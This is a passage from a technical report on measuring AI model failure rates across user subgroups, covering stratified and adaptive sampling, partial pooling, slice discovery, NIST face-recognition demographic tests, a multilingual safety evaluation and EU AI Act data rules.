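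The forecasts depend on ten data points, so they can change a lot from one sample to another. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to samples 1,000 times larger than the original, but a popular product receives far more messages than that. The forecasts also rely on the test prompts and the real ones coming from the same distribution.

That assumption alone doesn't protect small groups. If a group supplies 0.1% of the traffic, a random sample of 900 prompts has a 41% chance of including none of the group's prompts. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from other people's prompts. If the group's prompts are much riskier than those, the forecast will be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

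## Designing a test that covers the whole population

A random sample can miss a small group completely. A tester can prevent this by deciding in advance how many test cases to draw from each group. The procedure has five steps: describe who will use the model and in what proportions, choose the groups to measure, allocate the test cases, report every group's result with its uncertainty, and repeat the test when the model or its users change.

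### Describing the users and choosing groups

Logs from an existing product show how its requests divide by language, country and type of customer. A company entering a new country has no such logs and must rely on census figures, sales plans or a local partner. It also has to choose whether to count people or requests, since a few heavy users can dominate a count of requests.

Estimates of each group's share of requests can be rough at first, because a tester who measures each group's failure rate separately can change the shares later without running new tests. In the earlier example, the model fails on 30% of one group's requests and 1% of everyone else's. If the group sends 2% of requests, the overall failure rate is 1.58%. A customer that gets 20% of its requests from that group can use the same two failure rates to calculate its own overall rate, 6.8%.

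Known risks suggest some of the groups to measure, such as people who write in languages that are scarce in the training data. Usage data can suggest others, such as people in a country where users often rephrase their questions or give up. Local people can find problems that neither source reveals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes an exercise in Singapore in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested language models for stereotypes in regional languages and drew out more than 1,000 of them.

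People often disagree about where a group begins and ends. In its face-recognition tests, NIST takes a person's sex from the photo's records and uses country of birth to approximate ethnicity, which puts a country's ethnic minorities in the same group as its majority. Rough labels usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people labelled as members of the failing group belong elsewhere, its 30% failure rate will appear as about 24%. A tester can record the most specific fact available, such as country of birth or the language of the message, and report the results under more than one grouping when people dispute the boundary.

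Each added group needs more test cases and creates another chance of a false alarm, so the tester should keep the main list of groups short and finalize it before seeing any results.

### Allocating the cases

*Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups and draws a chosen number of cases at random from each. The standard error of a group's failure rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_g(1-r_g)}{n_g}},$$

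where $r_g$ is the rate and $n_g$ is the number of cases from the group. With 10 of 500 cases, a group with a 30% failure rate has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. With 250 cases it is 2.9.

A sample with 250 cases from the group and 250 from everyone else doesn't match the population, and its raw failure rate would be about 15.5%. Weighting each case by the number of requests it represents corrects this. Suppose the 500 cases come from 100,000 requests, 2,000 of them from the group. The tester has drawn one in 8 of the group's requests and one in 392 of the others, so each case from the group counts as 8 requests and each of the others counts as 392. The group's 75 expected failures then represent 600 failures in the population, and the 2.5 expected failures among the others represent 980. The total is 1,580 failures in 100,000 requests, which gives the correct rate of 1.58%.

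The table shows what different splits of 500 cases do to the standard errors, in percentage points.

| Cases from the group | Cases from everyone else | Error for the group | Error for everyone else | Error for the overall rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 490 | 14.5 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 43 | 457 | 7.0 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 150 | 350 | 3.7 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 250 | 250 | 2.9 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

An equal split makes the majority's standard error about 40% larger, although it is still well under one point. Giving the group 43 cases instead of its proportional ten makes the estimate of the overall rate more precise, because the group's results vary much more than everyone else's. The 43 comes from Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey statistics that gives each group cases in proportion to $w_g\sqrt{r_g(1-r_g)}$, where $w_g$ is its share of the population. The estimate becomes less precise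 than under proportional sampling only if the group has more than about 150 cases. But if the group turns out to fail no more often than anyone else, moving cases to it makes the overall estimate less precise.

#### Why the draw within each group must be random

Weights work only if the tester knows each case's chance of selection. Complaints and flagged conversations are easy to collect, but nobody knows how likely a bad response was to produce one. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the resulting bias on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained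 the true value far less than 95% of the time.

#### Moving effort toward suspected failures

Using Neyman's rule requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to find. *Adaptive sampling* deals with this by testing in rounds and using early results to allocate later cases.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 cases to divide among 20 groups, and the system fails on 30% of cases from one group and 1% of cases from the others. The tester runs 25 cases on each group, then divides the remaining 500 equally among the groups with at least two failures. The high-failure group qualifies 99.8% of the time, and an average of 0.5 other groups also qualify by chance. The high-failure group therefore usually gets at least 275 cases in total, compared with 50 under an even split.

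Follow-up testing must use new cases, and the estimate of a flagged group's failure rate should come from those cases alone, because the results that led to the flag overstate the rate on average. This design also often misses groups with moderate failure rates. A group with a 5% failure rate would be flagged only 36% of the time, and a group with no failures in 25 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 11%.

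Kawano and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmarking method by Wu and colleagues that chooses questions adaptively within a fixed budget and predicts the remaining answers from other models' past results.

### Groups with few cases

Some groups have sent only a few dozen requests, too few for any allocation to help. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) says testers tend to drop such groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can average together results for people with little in common.

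*Partial pooling* keeps the groups separate but lets each borrow information from the others. In the standard version, the Fay–Herriot model, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$a_g\,z_g+(1-a_g)\,m_g,\qquad a_g=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_g}.$$

Here $z_g$ is the group's observed rate, and $d_g$ is its squared standard error. The rate a tester would expect from the other groups is $m_g$, and $\sigma$ measures how widely true rates vary around it. A small group has a large $d_g$, so its estimate moves most of the way from $z_g$ to $m_g$.

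Suppose groups typically fail 5% of the time and $\sigma$ is three points. A group with three failures in 20 cases has an observed rate of 15%, a standard error of eight points, and a pooled estimate of 6.2%. If the same 15% came from 250 cases, the pooled estimate would be 11.4%.

For most small groups, 6.2% is a better guess than 15%. But pooling assumes that groups are fairly similar, and the purpose of this procedure is to find one that isn't. With the same settings, a group with six failures in 20 cases would get a pooled estimate of 7%, even though its true rate might well be 30%. A real analysis would estimate $\sigma$ from the data, and an extreme group would increase that estimate somewhat. Testers should publish the raw rate and its interval beside the pooled rate, and never clear a group on the pooled rate alone.

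#### How much pooling helped in practice

Kawano and colleagues tested partial pooling on data in which they already knew every answer. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 task types from 932 questions, about 27 per type. The raw estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Pulling every estimate toward one shared average barely reduced the error. It fell to 5.9 points when they also accounted for how difficult the questions had been for earlier models and shared more information between related task types. Without pooling, the same improvement would take roughly 75% more questions.

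Researchers used a 10% sample of PRISM to estimate user satisfaction for 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type. In one such sample, pooling narrowed the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7, on a scale from 1 to 100, for the quarter of combinations with the least precise raw estimates. These combinations also had the lowest satisfaction.

None of these categories is a group of people, so the study gives only indirect evidence about countries or dialects. The PRISM error scores also weight each combination by its share of traffic, so they reveal least about the rarest ones. The intervals on the task data contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time on average, but they could still have usually missed it for one unusual task.

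Customers of the same model, such as several small hospitals, can also pool their results. *SureMap* (2024) finds that each customer can get better estimates for its own small groups by using data from other customers' tests. If none of these methods is possible, an accurate entry for a group with no failures in 20 cases is a failure rate "between 0% and 14%".

#### Reducing the cost of grading

If a test covers 50 groups with 250 cases each and a person spends five minutes on each response, grading takes about 1,040 hours. An AI judge is much faster, but it may be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The judge grades every response, and people grade a random sample from each group. For each group, the tester then adds the average amount by which the human grades exceed the judge's in the sample to the judge's average for the whole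 group. If the judge rates 10% of a group's responses as bad, and in a sample of 100 people find six more bad responses than the judge did, the estimate is 16%.

This removes the judge's average bias within each group, but a poor judge adds noise. In Kawano and colleagues' test on 34 task types, the basic method with a weak predictor raised the error from 8.2 points to about 10.5. A version that adjusts how much it relies on the predictor kept the error at or slightly below 8.2.

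### Finding groups that nobody listed

The sampling plan covers only groups that someone thought of. *Slice discovery* searches graded test results for other groups, or slices, with many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known method for images and medical signals, and cites the collapsed-lung detector as an example of the problem.

Domino starts with a network that converts both inputs and text into lists of numbers, or *embeddings*, so that a picture and a phrase with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the test cases into clusters by maximising

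$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is a cluster, $z_i$ is the embedding of case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer. A larger $\gamma$ makes the clusters depend more on the type of error and less on what the inputs have in common. To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a prepared list.

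Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems where they already knew which slice the model handled badly. Some slices were rare, some had unreliable labels, and some, such as collapsed lungs without drains, broke a correlation that held in the rest of the data. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and ranked the correct name for the slice first in about 35% of the image problems. In natural images, a simple method that sorts cases by the right answer and the model's answer did better than Domino on the slices that broke a correlation.

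The benchmark compares each known slice with the best match among all the slices a tool returns, so wrong suggestions don't lower the tool's score. A tester should treat each suggestion as a hypothesis and check it on cases that weren't used in the search. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security, and say that testers still need accurately labelled, representative test sets.

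For a chatbot, a language model can write the descriptions by listing the features of each conversation, and software can then search for features that often occur with failures. The search tool SURF, described earlier, uses similar lists to write new prompts. A search of graded results can find only what the sample contains. If a uniform sample of 500 includes only three failures from the bad group, a clustering method is unlikely to detect the group, so stratified sampling helps here too.

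### Reporting every group: NIST's face-recognition tests

A report should give each group's share of the population, number of cases, failure rate and uncertainty interval, with the worst group's rate next to the average. The worst group's measured rate can overstate its true rate because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. If 50 groups all had a true failure rate of 5% and each was tested on 100 cases, at least one would show a rate of 10% or more about three times in four. The tester should therefore test the worst group again on new cases before publishing its rate.

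NIST has published results in roughly this form for years. Its 2019 report on demographic differences used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. NIST found that false positives, in which an algorithm matches photos of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person, varied much less.

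The current method in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. NIST sets one threshold per algorithm so that the algorithm wrongly matches about one in 33,000 pairs of different people overall. It then measures each group's false match rate by comparing good portraits of different people in that group. For every algorithm, it reports the best and worst groups, the ratio between their rates, the ratio of the worst rate to the average, and several measures of spread.

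Using a single threshold for all groups is important because adjusting it for each group could hide the differences between them. NIST measures false negatives separately, using photos from airport immigration desks, because poor photography is the main cause of these errors. For instance, a camera may underexpose dark skin or sit at the wrong height for a tall person.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives recent figures for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, each compared with others from the same country.

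| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---:|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghana is about 15 times the rate for Poland, and all five rates are higher than the overall rate of one in 33,000. On the same chart, comparisons between Polish and Ghanaian men produced a false match about once in a million or less, so an average that includes such easy pairs is a poor guide to the rate for harder ones.

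The ratio between groups' false positive rates can mislead on its own. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the worst group's rate is often more than 100 times the best group's, while the absolute difference is often below 1%. In Grother's figures, the difference between Ghana and Poland is only 0.06 percentage points. That gap hardly matters when one man unlocks one phone, but if the algorithm compares a man's photo with photos of 1,000 other men from the same country, one pair at a time, the chance of at least one false match is about 48% for Ghana and 4% for Poland (assuming independent comparisons). A report should give both the ratio and the absolute rates, and say how people will use the system.

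Good laboratory results don't guarantee good results in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the chain from doing this for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The same paper reports at least nine wrongful arrests in the US linked to face-recognition errors as of March 2026.

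### Joint tests in several languages

Few developers have enough fluent speakers to check every language, but governments can share the work. An initial joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, listed by the Korea AISI, showed that multilingual testing was feasible but that the institutes needed to agree on methods. A second, larger exercise, whose report first appeared in June 2025, involved Singapore, Japan, the UK, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

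*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking* (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. An AI judge and human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

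On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The rates were slightly lower in most other languages than in English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate. Results were worst for jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's responses were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

On privacy, by contrast, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other. The smaller gap could easily be chance. With 148 privacy prompts, 8 points is less than two standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent, and English was compared with the best of several languages.

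The AI judge was a larger problem, disagreeing with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are as large as many of the gaps between languages, so a comparison that relied on the judge alone could have ranked the languages wrongly. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The institutes based their results on the human grades, but most languages had few annotators and the results came from one run.

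The exercise also shows why translation isn't enough. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some of the prompts no longer described misuse under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and cultural references to each setting, and running every test several times.

### Repeating the test

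After a model update, the tester should give the old and new models the same cases, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. The tester should also add new cases, since the developer may have tuned the model to the old ones. NIST guards against such tuning with sequestered datasets, which developers can't see. When only the mix of users changes, reweighting the existing results may be enough, but testing for a new kind of user requires new cases.

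Hospitals can fit this into the repeated local validation described earlier. A developer that uses deployment simulation can draw a fixed number of past conversations from each language or country instead of sampling them uniformly. Replaying those conversations then gives results for groups that already use the system, with little extra work.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act makes part of this procedure a legal duty for high-risk systems, which, according to the law firm Cooley, include those used in hiring, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. Article 10, as published by the European Commission, requires training, validation and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. The data must also reflect characteristics "particular to the specific geographical, contextual,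 behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires.

Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases and doesn't require developers to publish results by group. A developer could argue that ten cases in 500 accurately represent a group that makes up 2% of the population, but the article's reference to statistical properties supports a stricter reading, in which each group needs enough cases to measure the system's performance for that group. A general coding assistant may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 10 wouldn't protect the badly served customers in the report's opening example.

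Developers don't have to comply yet. The technical standards were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty. It now takes effect on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The same law moved the rule on sensitive data from Article 10(5) to a new article. Under *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and record why they needed it. The article extends this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk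 systems and to developers and deployers of other AI, but it doesn't oblige them to test.

Privacy regulators had worried that the permission would be too broad. The National Law Review reports that two EU data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for it to remain limited to cases where it is strictly necessary, and the final law kept that condition. Testing many of the groups discussed here doesn't require the permission, because language, country, education and employer aren't on the list of sensitive categories. Ordinary data protection law still covers this information.

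The deletion rule for the sensitive categories makes repeated testing harder. Developers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so they may have to collect the same information again to check the next model.
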